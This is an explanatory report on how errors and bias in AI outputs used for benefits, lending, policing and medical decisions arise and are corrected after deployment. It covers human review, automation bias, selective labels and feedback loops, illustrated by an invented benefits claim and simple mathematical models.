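# Bias and error in AI outputs used for consequential decisions, and how they are corrected after deployment

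## How an AI output becomes a decision, and who can correct it

Public agencies, hospitals, employers, police forces and courts use AI systems to help them decide about people. A system's output may be a score, a label, a match between two records, a recommendation or a piece of text. A person or an automatic process then acts on it, for example by stopping a payment, operating on a patient or rejecting a job applicant. Some outputs are wrong, and some are wrong more often for one group of people than for another. The developer, the organisation that builds the system, usually tests it before release. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for the US standards institute NIST, that such tests mostly run in controlled settings and miss much of what happens in real use. Much of the work of finding and correcting errors therefore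 happens after deployment, when the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, is already making decisions with it.

### One claim, from score to training data

In an invented example, Dana cleans offices for two employers and applies for help with her rent. Her pay changes from week to week and she has moved twice in a year. She has told the truth and is entitled to the money. The benefits agency runs every new claim through a model that a contractor trained on past claims, and the model gives hers a fraud score of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agency automatically pays claims that score below 0.8 and sends the rest, including Dana's, to a member of staff.

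The reviewer is the person who sees the output and can accept, change or reject it before the decision takes effect. He opens Dana's file with the flag already on the screen, and her irregular pay now looks to him like undeclared work. He writes to ask for bank statements, but the letter goes to her previous address. After three weeks without a reply, he refuses the claim and enters "suspected undeclared income" in her record. He could have overridden the flag, which means departing from it, rightly or wrongly.

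The city's housing office checks the agency's records before it offers a tenancy and finds the entry, as does the office that pays childcare subsidies. Both see only a colleague's written finding, without the score, so neither knows that a model prompted the case. A year later the contractor retrains the model on recent claims, with Dana's refusal counted as a correctly detected fraud. The model now scores people with irregular pay and a recent move a little higher than before. This is a feedback loop, in which decisions shaped by a system produce the data its owners later use to judge or retrain it.

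The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a system that partly resembles this example. It uses a machine-learning model to score requests for advances on the first payment of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's official record of the system, describes protections that Dana's agency lacks. A high-scoring request goes to an employee who does not see the score or know that a model picked the case. The employee also receives randomly chosen control cases, mixed in with the flagged ones. A claimant who is refused can ask again, and the refusal does not automatically defeat the underlying benefit claim, which limits the effect of a mistake.

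The training data are a weaker spot because the model learns from the outcomes of past requests, which can be wrong or unknown. In its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP counts a flag as correct when the employee refused to pay. It thus treats the refusal as the outcome label, the later fact that shows whether an output was right. But a refusal can be a mistake, as it was in Dana's case. And when a request goes through without review, nobody may ever learn whether it was fraudulent, so the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. The control cases help because they are a sample that the model did not choose. Measured against that sample, the model finds fraud risk at about three times the rate of random selection.

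### Kinds of error and where they come from

An error is an output that is wrong in a particular case, measured against the facts or an agreed standard. In Dana's case, the error is the flag, not the score, because a score of 0.87 allows for some honest claimants. Her flag is a false positive, meaning that her claim should not have been flagged. A false negative is a miss, such as a forged claim that scores 0.2 and goes straight to payment. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. False positives can be numerous. According to The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), two-thirds of the housing benefit claims that an earlier DWP system marked as high risk over three years were legitimate.

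Bias is error that falls systematically in one direction, or on one group more than another. For example, a model might flag honest shift workers twice as often as honest office workers. Bias is harder to establish than a single error. In its assessment of the advances model, DWP compared how often the model flagged each group with how often staff then refused the flagged requests. The model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but staff refused both at the same rate. The difference in flagging still matters when refusal rates are equal. If the model flags 10% of one group and 5% of another, and staff refuse 40% of the flagged requests in each, then for every 1,000 requests from each group, 60 people in the first and 30 in the second would be flagged and then paid. The evidence of bias was clearer for some age groups, which the model flagged more often and with a smaller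 share of correct flags. Age was the only legally protected characteristic DWP could test, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its equality questions. The department decided to retrain the model and keep using it in the meantime.

Drift is a change in cases, data or practice after release that alters how well a system performs. If app-based work spreads until half the city has irregular pay, Dana's agency will flag a growing number of honest people even though no one has changed the model.

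Automation bias, by contrast, is a fault in how people use outputs. It is the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what it does not flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that check software for security flaws, uses the standard names for these two mistakes, errors of commission and errors of omission. Dana's reviewer makes an error of commission if he has payslips that match her form and refuses her anyway. He makes an error of omission if he passes a forged tenancy agreement in the next file because nothing on the screen marked it. Research on aviation and monitoring tasks found both errors with older, non-AI automation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, though its size seems to vary by task, interface and accountability. *Stuck on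 Suggestions* (2026) sets out a strict measure of commission errors for pathology, which counts only the cases where someone had the right answer first and gave it up for a wrong output.

AI outputs go wrong for several common reasons. Sometimes the data leave people out. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) gives the example of a Boston app that gathered reports of bad roads from drivers' smartphones, and so risked undercounting potholes in areas where fewer people could afford a smartphone. Sometimes the developer chooses a poor stand-in for what they want to measure. An employer who defines a good worker as one who is rarely late will mark down people who live far from the office, however well they work. Developers may also use past decisions as a stand-in, but these carry the prejudices of the people who made them. Zuiderveen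 Borgesius describes a British medical school that built a program from its old admission files in the 1980s. The program reproduced the selectors' bias against women and applicants from immigrant backgrounds.

Systems that generate text can also invent facts. A summary of Dana's file might mention a second bank account that appears in none of her documents. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of military decision-making, observes that AI errors are now often plausible like this rather than obvious, so a hurried reader has little to notice. A system can also perform worse in real use than in its trial. *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, recalls that the DWP justified its housing benefit system with a pilot in which two out of three high-risk cases had the wrong amount of benefit. In three years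 of real use, only about one in three did.

### Five points of correction

Deployers rely most on human reviewers. DWP calls the human decision the "ultimate safeguard" in its advances system. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports the same assurance, that staff will make all decisions, about a model being tested to choose which existing claims to check. Reviewers often have evidence that the model lacked, and they can correct a decision before it does harm. But because they see one case at a time, they cannot tell when they are repeating a mistake, such as refusing forty honest cleaners in a row. If they see only flagged cases, they also cannot catch false negatives.

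Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when something is wrong. They stress that intervening requires both the understanding to recognise a problem and the power to act on it. In their hospital example, these are divided among several people. A radiologist who spots a mistake in an AI-generated report corrects it for that patient. A clinical safety officer, who watches the totals, notices a pattern of false alarms. Suspending the tool for the affected uses and reporting the fault to the vendor falls to the clinical lead. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the means to do so.

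The affected person often knows the facts best, as Dana knows what hours she worked. But she may not know that a model flagged her, and she can challenge only the decision in her own case. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that being told the reasons for a decision is of limited use here, because the organisation chooses what to explain. She needs a way to test whether the decision was correct, for instance by changing an input and seeing whether the result changes. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes contesting a decision one believes is wrong from seeking recourse, where one accepts that the decision is right but still wants to reverse it. Advice to find steadier work would be recourse, and it would not help someone who had been honest in the first place. Appeals also miss most false negatives, because a fraudster will not complain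 about being paid, and a patient whose tumour the software missed does not yet know about the error.

The deployer can see all the outputs, decisions and complaints together, if it looks. It can also change nearly everything around the model: the threshold, the staffing, the letters, and whether payments stop before or after an enquiry. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes a case in which a deployer caused harm through such changes and then repaired some of it. The system used data matching rather than machine learning, but its outputs became decisions in the same way. HMRC, the tax authority that pays child benefit, used Home Office travel records to find claimants who seemed to have left the country. In the 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs of continuing work in the UK, which removed 12% of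 the matches. For the rollout in August 2025, HMRC had only temporary staff, judged the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. It opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payment at the start of each. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Ireland, over the land border, appeared to have emigrated.

By mid-October the harm was clear from claimants' phone calls and accounts in the press. HMRC changed the process within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble, brought back a simpler payroll check and reinstated some payments automatically. The National Audit Office estimates that 38% of the investigated matches in the rollout were confirmed as ineligible, compared with 54% in the pilot. HMRC attributes the difference to letting people confirm their eligibility by phone. The correction was fast for government, but HMRC could not say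 how long it took on average to restore a payment. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

Researchers, journalists, courts and regulators can ask questions that nobody inside the deploying organisation has a reason to ask, and courts and some regulators can order changes. What they see depends largely on what the deployer releases or the law compels it to disclose. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many referrals proved right and how the rates differed between groups. The reply in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) was that DWP does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, and it contained none of the rates. The Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain after Brexit, visited DWP and saw classified material. It was assured that the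 advances model does not use nationality as a risk factor, but it could not publish the details (IMA, 2026).

Campaigners have managed to obtain some material. In *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, Big Brother Watch cites internal analyses that showed disparities in the advances model, and accuses the department of going to court to keep other details secret. The department's top official wrote in a letter, quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, that over three years staff refused around 7,000 requests the model had flagged, directly saving less than £5 million. A false-positive rate can't be calculated from that figure without the number of flagged requests that staff approved.

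The developer can see the code, the training data and the test results, and can change the model for every deployer at once, but it usually cannot see what happened to Dana. Rao and colleagues found repeated complaints that developers and deployers each hold only part of the information, and that privacy promises to business customers can prevent them from sharing it. DWP does not have this split between developer and deployer because it built its advances model itself.

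### Three different repairs

If Dana wins an appeal, the agency reverses one decision and pays her rent. If it also learns that the model makes errors when pay is irregular, it can fix the system by retraining the model, raising the threshold or sending letters to the right address. Neither step undoes all the effects of the earlier decisions. The entry is still in Dana's record, she has still lost the tenancy, the false example is still in the training data, and a reviewer has learned to distrust cleaners with two jobs.

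Those traces are the hardest thing to undo, mainly because nobody has a list of them. The housing office acted on a colleague's note that did not mention the model, and the benefits agency may not know that anyone read the note. Even if it did, it could not reopen another office's decision. People who were wrongly refused and never appealed are hard to find because their refusals appear as successes in the outcome data, which is the obvious place to look. A new model trained on the same data can learn the same mistake. A software update cannot remove the reviewer's suspicion, and if he carries it into decisions made without the system, that is bias inheritance. A participant in one of the workshops behind the NIST study asked, "If harm arises, is there some way to backtrack?" Rao and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems of monitoring. HMRC's case was unusually easy because it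 involved one rollout and a few months of decisions, and HMRC had a complete list of the people it had written to.

### The kinds of evidence

Different kinds of evidence show different things about how well correction works. A mathematical model can show what follows from stated assumptions about workload or retraining, but it involves no real reviewers. In an experiment, researchers plant the wrong outputs, so they know which ones participants should have rejected and can isolate what affected their choices, though participants seldom have much at stake. Field studies and audits cover real decisions, but often it is unclear what the right decision would have been. Inquiries and courts can compel organisations to hand over emails and logs, so their records are the best source on who knew of an error and how long they took to act. However, they tend to cover the worst cases, and only those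 that somebody discovered. Counts of appeals, recalls and incident reports give some idea of scale, but include only errors that someone noticed and reported. Studies of monitoring practice describe what organisations check once a system is in use, but don't establish whether those checks catch errors.

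## What simple models show about review and feedback

A simple mathematical model can show how good reviewers would have to be for a human check to be worth having, though not how well real reviewers perform. Reviewers correct some of a system's errors but add some of their own, so a check can increase the number of wrong decisions. Simple models also show how errors persist in the data that deployers use to evaluate and retrain their systems.

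### When a human check reduces errors

Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and gets a share *e* of them wrong. A reviewer catches a share *c* of the wrong outputs, but also overturns a share *f* of the right ones by mistake. Two kinds of error remain after the review: the wrong outputs he missed, *e*(1 − *c*), and the right outputs he spoiled, (1 − *e*)*f*. The final error rate is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

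and it is lower than *e* only if

*f* < *ce* / (1 − *e*).

If a system handles 10,000 cases with an error rate of 5%, 500 outputs are wrong and 9,500 are right. A reviewer who corrects 60% of the wrong outputs (*c*) and makes 2% of the right ones wrong (*f*) misses 200 errors and adds 190, which reduces the total from 500 to 390. A weaker reviewer, with *c* = 40% and *f* = 3%, misses 300 errors and adds 285. The total is then 585, which is more than if nobody had checked. Colleagues could easily believe that this review works, because it still corrects 200 errors.

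The condition gets harder to meet as systems improve. The table shows this for the better reviewer, holding the 60% and 2% figures fixed as the system's error rate falls.

| System's error rate | Errors in 10,000 cases without review | Errors after review | Review helps only if *f* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 580 | 6.7% |
| 5% | 500 | 390 | 3.2% |
| 1% | 100 | 238 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 204 | 0.06% |

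When the system is wrong 1% of the time, it produces 99 right outputs for every wrong one, so this reviewer adds more errors than he fixes, even though he rarely changes a right output to a wrong one. He adds as many as he fixes when the system is wrong about 3.2% of the time.

The relevant error rate is the one among the cases the reviewer sees, which can be very different from the system's overall rate. Among the housing benefit claims that DWP's earlier system flagged, *e* was about two-thirds, so the condition becomes *f* < 2*c*, which almost any reviewer who looks at the files will meet. A deployer with an accurate system can apply this by sending only doubtful cases to review. Suppose the system makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases, and 70 of them fall among the 1,000 cases where it is least certain. If the reviewer checks only those 1,000, about 77 errors remain, compared with 238 if he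 checks everything. This approach depends on the system's errors being concentrated in the cases where it is least certain.

The formula gives all errors equal weight. A hospital that considers a missed tumour far worse than an unnecessary scan might reasonably accept a check that leads to more errors overall but fewer missed tumours.

A good reviewer may also leave bias largely unchanged. Suppose the system is wrong for 4% of one group and 8% of another, and the reviewer catches 60% of the errors in both. The remaining error rates are 1.6% and 3.2%, so the second group's rate is still twice the first's. The gap has shrunk from 4 percentage points to 1.6, which matters to the people spared errors, but the ratio is the same. The reviewer would have to catch 80% of the second group's errors to bring its rate down to 1.6% as well. If the reviewer catches 60% of the errors in both groups but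 also overturns 2% of the correct outputs, the final error rates are 3.5% and 5.0%. The ratio is smaller, mostly because the reviewer has added new errors to both groups.

So far we have made the generous assumption that *c* and *f* stay fixed as the system changes. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on the limits of human checking, cites evidence that inspectors miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. If so, *c* falls just as the condition becomes harder to meet. A rise in volume can also outweigh a lower error rate. In the paper's example, AI triples the number of applications to a review agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, and harmful approvals rise by half.

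Pay can make this worse. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) uses a version of the formula in which reviewers never change a right output to a wrong one, so checking can only help. Even then, if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final result, the cost of getting reviewers to keep checking grows without limit as the system improves. This is because a reviewer can score 99.9% by approving every output of a system that is right 99.9% of the time.

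### When reviewer and system make the same mistakes

A reviewer who gets 90% of cases right on his own will catch 90% of the system's errors only if the two err independently, meaning that the cases the system gets wrong are no harder for him than the rest. Often they are harder. A blurred scan can cause both the software and the radiologist to err, and both the model and the reviewer treated Dana's irregular pay as suspicious.

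Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the share of cases in which both are wrong as

*e*<sub>H</sub>*e*<sub>M</sub> + ρ√(*e*<sub>H</sub>(1 − *e*<sub>H</sub>)*e*<sub>M</sub>(1 − *e*<sub>M</sub>)).

Here *e*<sub>H</sub> and *e*<sub>M</sub> are the error rates of the human and the machine. The correlation ρ is zero if their errors are unrelated and rises as they err on the same cases more often. Suppose the system is wrong in 5% of 10,000 cases and the reviewer, working alone, is wrong in 10%. With ρ = 0, both are wrong in 50 cases, so the reviewer could correct up to 450 of the system's 500 errors. With ρ = 0.4, both are wrong in about 312 cases, so the reviewer could correct at most 188. The higher correlation lowers the maximum share of errors the reviewer could correct from 90% to 38%, even though both error rates stay the same.

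Guo and colleagues also derive a threshold for ρ. Above it, no rule that combines the two answers and their confidence levels can beat the better of the two alone, because the remaining disagreements are mostly cases where both are guessing. Their simple formula for the threshold is exact only when both are barely better than chance, so it is a poor guide for an accurate system. The proof does not cover discussion, in which a reviewer might reach an answer that neither side started with.

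A correlation of 0.4 between human and AI errors is realistic. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gave people and AI models the same 3,957 questions, many of them about whether an AI system had behaved safely. On the held-out test questions, the correlation was 0.41 between human and AI errors and 0.60 between the errors of two AI models from different companies. A second model would therefore have been a less independent check than a person.

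Their results also fit the review formula. Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3% of the questions. Groups of three people, answering without help, were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. If the human answer always replaced the model's, *c* would be about 37% and *f* about 24%. The formula requires *f* to be below 19% for accuracy to improve, so accuracy would fall to 62.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would score 78%, but Shi and colleagues tried many rules for choosing between the answers, most of them based on confidence, and on average did no better than the better single source.

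People's errors overlapped more with the AI's when they saw its suggestions. Those who saw candidate answers from Sonnet were right on 21% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong by itself, against 37% for those without help. This comparison between conditions was not a clean causal test, but it suggests that reviewers who can see the AI's output will catch fewer of its errors than their accuracy when working alone would imply. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for forecasting. Current models do not naturally make errors different enough from people's, and prompting them to make different errors helped little.

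### Errors that leave no outcome

To measure *e*, *c* or *f* in real use, a deployer has to know which decisions were right. Selective labels often prevent this, because the decision itself determines whether the outcome is observed. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him.

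Suppose 2,000 people apply for a loan. The lender accepts 1,000, of whom 900 repay and 100 default. It refuses the other 1,000, of whom 400 would have repaid. None of those 400 appears in the repayment data, so the lender sees only 100 of its 500 mistakes.

Now suppose the lender becomes stricter and refuses another 200 people, of whom 160 would have repaid and 40 would have defaulted. Wrong refusals rise from 400 to 560, and total errors from 500 to 620. But a manager who looks at the loan book will see an improvement, because the default rate drops from 10% to 7.5%.

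D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, met this problem when he advised a company that made very small loans. He could test a model where it was stricter than the loan officers, because they had approved those loans and the company knew whether borrowers had repaid. Where the model was more lenient, there was no loan and so no outcome to check. If a new model would accept 300 of the 1,000 refused applicants above, it might make 300 fewer errors than the current process or 300 more, and the lender cannot tell which from past data. D’Amour notes that the two kinds of error affect different people. Defaults cost the lender money, while wrong refusals harm applicants and are invisible to the lender. The lender is best placed to correct wrong refusals but has little financial reason to look for them.

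Standard statistical corrections give more weight to accepted people who resemble the refused ones, which requires that everyone had some chance of being accepted. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption is rarely reasonable, because people whom the experts always turn away never enter the data. A judge or loan officer may also act on things nobody recorded, such as how a defendant behaved in court. Two defendants with identical files may then differ in ways that affected both the decision and the outcome. In that situation, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can give only a range for how well an algorithm would do, unless it adds further assumptions.

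A randomised trial solves part of the problem. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who assign cases at random to decision-makers with or without AI assistance. If each arm has 1,000 loan applicants, both should contain about the same number of people who would repay, because the split is random. If the arm with AI lends to 20 more people who do repay, it must have wrongly refused about 20 fewer. The trial can therefore measure the difference in wrong refusals between the arms, but not the total in either. The method also assumes that who or what approved a loan does not affect the borrower's behaviour.

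### Records that reproduce themselves

Missing outcomes do more damage when they become part of a feedback loop. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives lending as an example, but the best-known mathematical model is about policing.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models one police officer and two districts, A and B. The crime record is an urn with one ball for each recorded incident, red for A and black for B. Every day the police draw a ball at random, send the officer to the district it represents and put the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour. Each district's chance of a patrol is therefore proportional to its share of the recorded incidents, and new incidents are recorded only in the district being patrolled.

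Suppose the true crime rates are equal, and a patrol in either district finds an incident one day in ten. For some historical reason, the record starts with 60 incidents in A and 40 in B. Over the next 1,000 days, the officer spends about 600 in A and 400 in B, and logs about 60 new incidents in A and 40 in B. The record is now about 120 to 80, the same 60/40 split as before. The new data seem to confirm the forecast, but they mostly reflect where the officer went.

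Ensign and colleagues show that the long-run split is a random draw from a beta distribution set by the two starting counts. With counts of 60 and 40, the average is 60%, and about 95% of runs settle between 50% and 69%. With counts of 6 and 4, that range widens to roughly 30% to 86%, because a few early finds can shift the split much more. The split does not tend back towards 50/50 in either case, even though the true rates are equal.

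The outcome is more extreme in a variant of the model where the police send every patrol to the district with the higher count. District A gets all 1,000 days and adds 100 incidents to the record, which becomes 160 to 40. After another 1,000 days it is 260 to 40, so A's share has risen from 60% to 87%, and it keeps rising towards 100%. Because no patrols go to B, crime there could double without changing the record.

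With proportional patrols, a small real difference also grows. If a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other, Ensign and colleagues prove that the second eventually gets every patrol, but this can take a very long time. Under the model's assumptions, a record that starts with 50 incidents in each district and never discards any would need over a trillion incidents before the second district held 90% of them. The shift is much faster when old incidents are dropped from the record, as they are in systems that train on recent data. In a simulation based on drug-use estimates for two districts of Oakland, each recorded incident had a 1% chance of being dropped per round. Within 1,000 days, the simulated police were sending all patrols to one district, although a split matching the true rates would have been 57 to 43.

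Ensign and colleagues propose that the more often police patrol a district, the larger the share of its discovered incidents they should leave out of the data. In the 60/40 example, they would keep 40% of the 60 new incidents from A and 60% of the 40 from B. That adds 24 incidents to each district's record, and the data gradually move towards the truth. A police force could filter its data this way without the software developer's help. Crimes that residents report don't depend on patrols, so including them also weakens the feedback loop, but doesn't remove it.

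The urn model greatly simplifies policing. In it, patrols never deter anyone, true crime rates never change, and officers find crime at exactly the rate at which it occurs. If residents of one district distrust the police and report less crime, the repair may fail. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, tested a richer model on Baltimore's crime data over 300 simulated days. They found feedback loops in both predictive policing and the older practice of sending officers to known hot spots. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate at first, but its bias grew faster. In some versions the loop sent more officers to White neighbourhoods, contrary to what earlier studies of other cities had suggested. A city therefore cannot infer which residents a loop will harm just from knowing that the loop exists.

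### Retraining on data the model has influenced

In the urn model, decisions affect which facts the police record, but in medicine they can change the outcome being predicted. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) considers a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die. If it wrongly predicts death and the doctors believe it, they may give the patient pain relief instead of treatment, and the patient dies. The hospital's data then show a correct prediction, and the next version of the model learns from it. False negatives do not reinforce themselves in the same way, because a patient who gets treatment and dies anyway is still recorded as a death.

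Adam and colleagues simulated this with 31,269 intensive-care stays from a Boston hospital, about 10% of which ended in death. They started with a false positive rate of 20%, relabeled false positives as deaths whenever doctors trusted the model, and retrained it repeatedly. When doctors always trusted the model, its false positive rate kept rising. Regular retraining beat a model not updated since 1997 when there was no feedback loop, but did worse than that model when there was one. Retraining only on the latest year's data, which earlier research had recommended for keeping up with change, was among the worst choices.

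The AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks patients from low to high risk, did not reveal the damage. In one test it stayed steady while the false positive rate rose, because the model still ranked patients well but the line between "will live" and "will die" had moved. The researchers could see this because they had kept a clean test set with the true outcomes. A hospital would not have one, since it can't know which of its dead patients would have survived with treatment. The researchers suggest watching for a sudden rise in the share of deaths that the model predicted, which managers might otherwise welcome as an improvement.

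The loop was slower when doctors followed the model only part of the time. When doctors trusted the model less as its errors increased, the loop slowed for one type of model but not for another. Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis, and its assumptions are harsh, since every false alarm that a doctor believes ends in a death. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that a warning of high risk can also prevent the illness by leading to early treatment. The useful warning would then look like a false alarm in the data, and retraining could teach the model to stop giving it.

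A model that starts without bias can become biased when it is retrained on outcomes that its own decisions helped to produce. In a simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), each decision by a recommender system raised or lowered the chance of the outcome it predicted by 20%. After about 10,000 steps of retraining, the model overrated one group and underrated the other by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

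Valdrighi and colleagues combine influenced data with selective labels, and prove that retraining only on accepted people can lead as far from the right model as the settings allow. In their example, this happens even though nobody's behaviour changes. All applicants would repay, but 90% are of a type that the current model rejects. The model is retrained only on the other 10%, who all repay, so each round strengthens its preference for their type. With full data it would treat both types alike. The example is deliberately rigid, because the model has a single weight that can favour one type only at the other's expense, but it shows that further rounds of data need not correct the mistake. In their lending simulation, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, reusing data from earlier rounds barely helped.

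Assuming the worst, within limits, about refused applicants did keep the model close to one trained on everyone's outcomes. The limits depend on how sharply the chance of repayment can differ between similar applicants, which a lender with a fixed cut-off cannot learn from accepted applicants alone. In one version of the experiment, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated this difference by accepting a few applicants at random, who serve the same purpose as DWP's control cases. A lender can measure the cost of this in extra defaults. Adam and colleagues rule out random decisions in hospitals, because clinicians would lose trust in a model that gave two similar patients different predictions. Their most effective remedy was to exclude every case the model had flagged from the retraining data.

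## Experiments on whether reviewers catch wrong outputs

Researchers have measured in many experiments how many wrong outputs reviewers catch and how many right ones they wrongly change. The results seem to conflict, because reviewers accept obvious mistakes from an AI system in some experiments and reject good advice in others. Differences in what the experiments compared explain much of this conflict.

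### Doctors with right and wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from short written descriptions. For each case, they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o and the usual medical references. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

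Assessors marked the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, their final choice and sensible next steps. Physicians given flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%, and the others averaged 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). On the final choice of diagnosis alone, the scores were 76.1% and 90.5%.

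These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases averaged about 23 points before adjustment. Only about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, so the errors probably lowered scores more among those who read them.

The control group also used ChatGPT, but with no planted errors in its recommendations, so the trial compares wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice. Suppose a physician would score 75% on a case alone and 85% with a correct recommendation. If he gets a wrong recommendation, recognises it and ignores it, he scores 75%, which the trial would show as a ten-point loss even though he wasn't misled. Some of the measured gap could therefore come from lacking a correct recommendation. The trial also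 did not apply the strict test from *Stuck on Suggestions*, which counts only people who had the right answer first and gave it up.

An earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), did include a group without AI. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, which summarises the trial, it had 50 physicians. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, and those with conventional resources 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. If good advice helps that little, the AI's errors caused most of the gap in the Pakistan trial. But the two trials used different doctors and gave them the AI's help in different ways, so this is only a rough estimate. Qazi's team has since tested a behavioural nudge to reduce doctors' over-reliance on AI, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM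 Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

### The same mistake from a colleague or an AI

People also accept mistakes from other people, so *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tests what the AI label adds. The researchers showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a clearly wrong mark of 5 out of 10. They told some teachers, chosen at random, that a colleague had given the mark, and told the rest that an AI grading system had. The 5 was too harsh for one version of the exercise, which deserved 8, and too lenient for the other, which deserved 2. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could work out the fair mark without judging the answers themselves. Each teacher then gave a mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

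When the mark was too harsh, the average distance was 1.38 points if the mark came from a colleague and 1.58 if it came from the AI, a raw difference of 0.20 points, or about 14%. The study's headline figure, a 22% larger gap, comes from a regression that adjusts for the teachers' subject, county, experience and other characteristics. The regression estimate of the difference is 0.30 points, with a confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.50.

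When the mark was too lenient, the averages were 1.93 for the colleague and 1.81 for the AI, with no reliable difference. The confidence interval for that difference includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. However, when Goulas and colleagues analysed both versions together, the label mattered significantly more for harsh errors than for lenient ones.

The wrong mark itself made more difference than its label. It was three points off, and on average between 46% and 64% of that error remained, whoever the teachers thought had given the mark. The teachers were experienced and had the answer key in front of them.

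Megalokonomou argues in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that harsh AI marks are harder to overturn because people see strictness in an AI, but not leniency, as a sign of competence. The teachers rated the grader's qualities after marking, and their ratings offer some support for this. Perceived ability statistically accounted for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks, and perceived responsibility for about 47%. These shares overlap because the researchers estimated each separately. For lenient marks, teachers rated the AI lower than the colleague on every quality, and those lower ratings were associated with fuller corrections.

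The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. The teachers gave their ratings after the mark, so some may have been justifying a choice they had already made. They also rated the AI's ability below the colleague's even when the mark was harsh, though the gap was smaller than when the mark was lenient. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred because they thought the AI was more able.

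*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found an effect in the opposite direction. A second reader checked a first opinion from either an AI system or another person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it had come from the AI. Screening with an AI first reader was still less accurate overall, at 80.8% against 85.0% with a human first reader, because the AI flagged more healthy women. An AI label therefore does not always make people more deferential, and the Greek result may depend on the profession or the task.

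### From simulated errors to real ones

A 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, which predates today's AI, covered research on clinical decision support, software that advises clinicians on matters such as diagnoses and prescriptions. It found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, so if clinicians get 20 cases in 100 wrong on their own, wrong advice would raise that to about 25. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* draws on the same field of research and lists conditions that make automation bias more likely, including heavy workloads, complex tasks, time pressure and confidence in the system.

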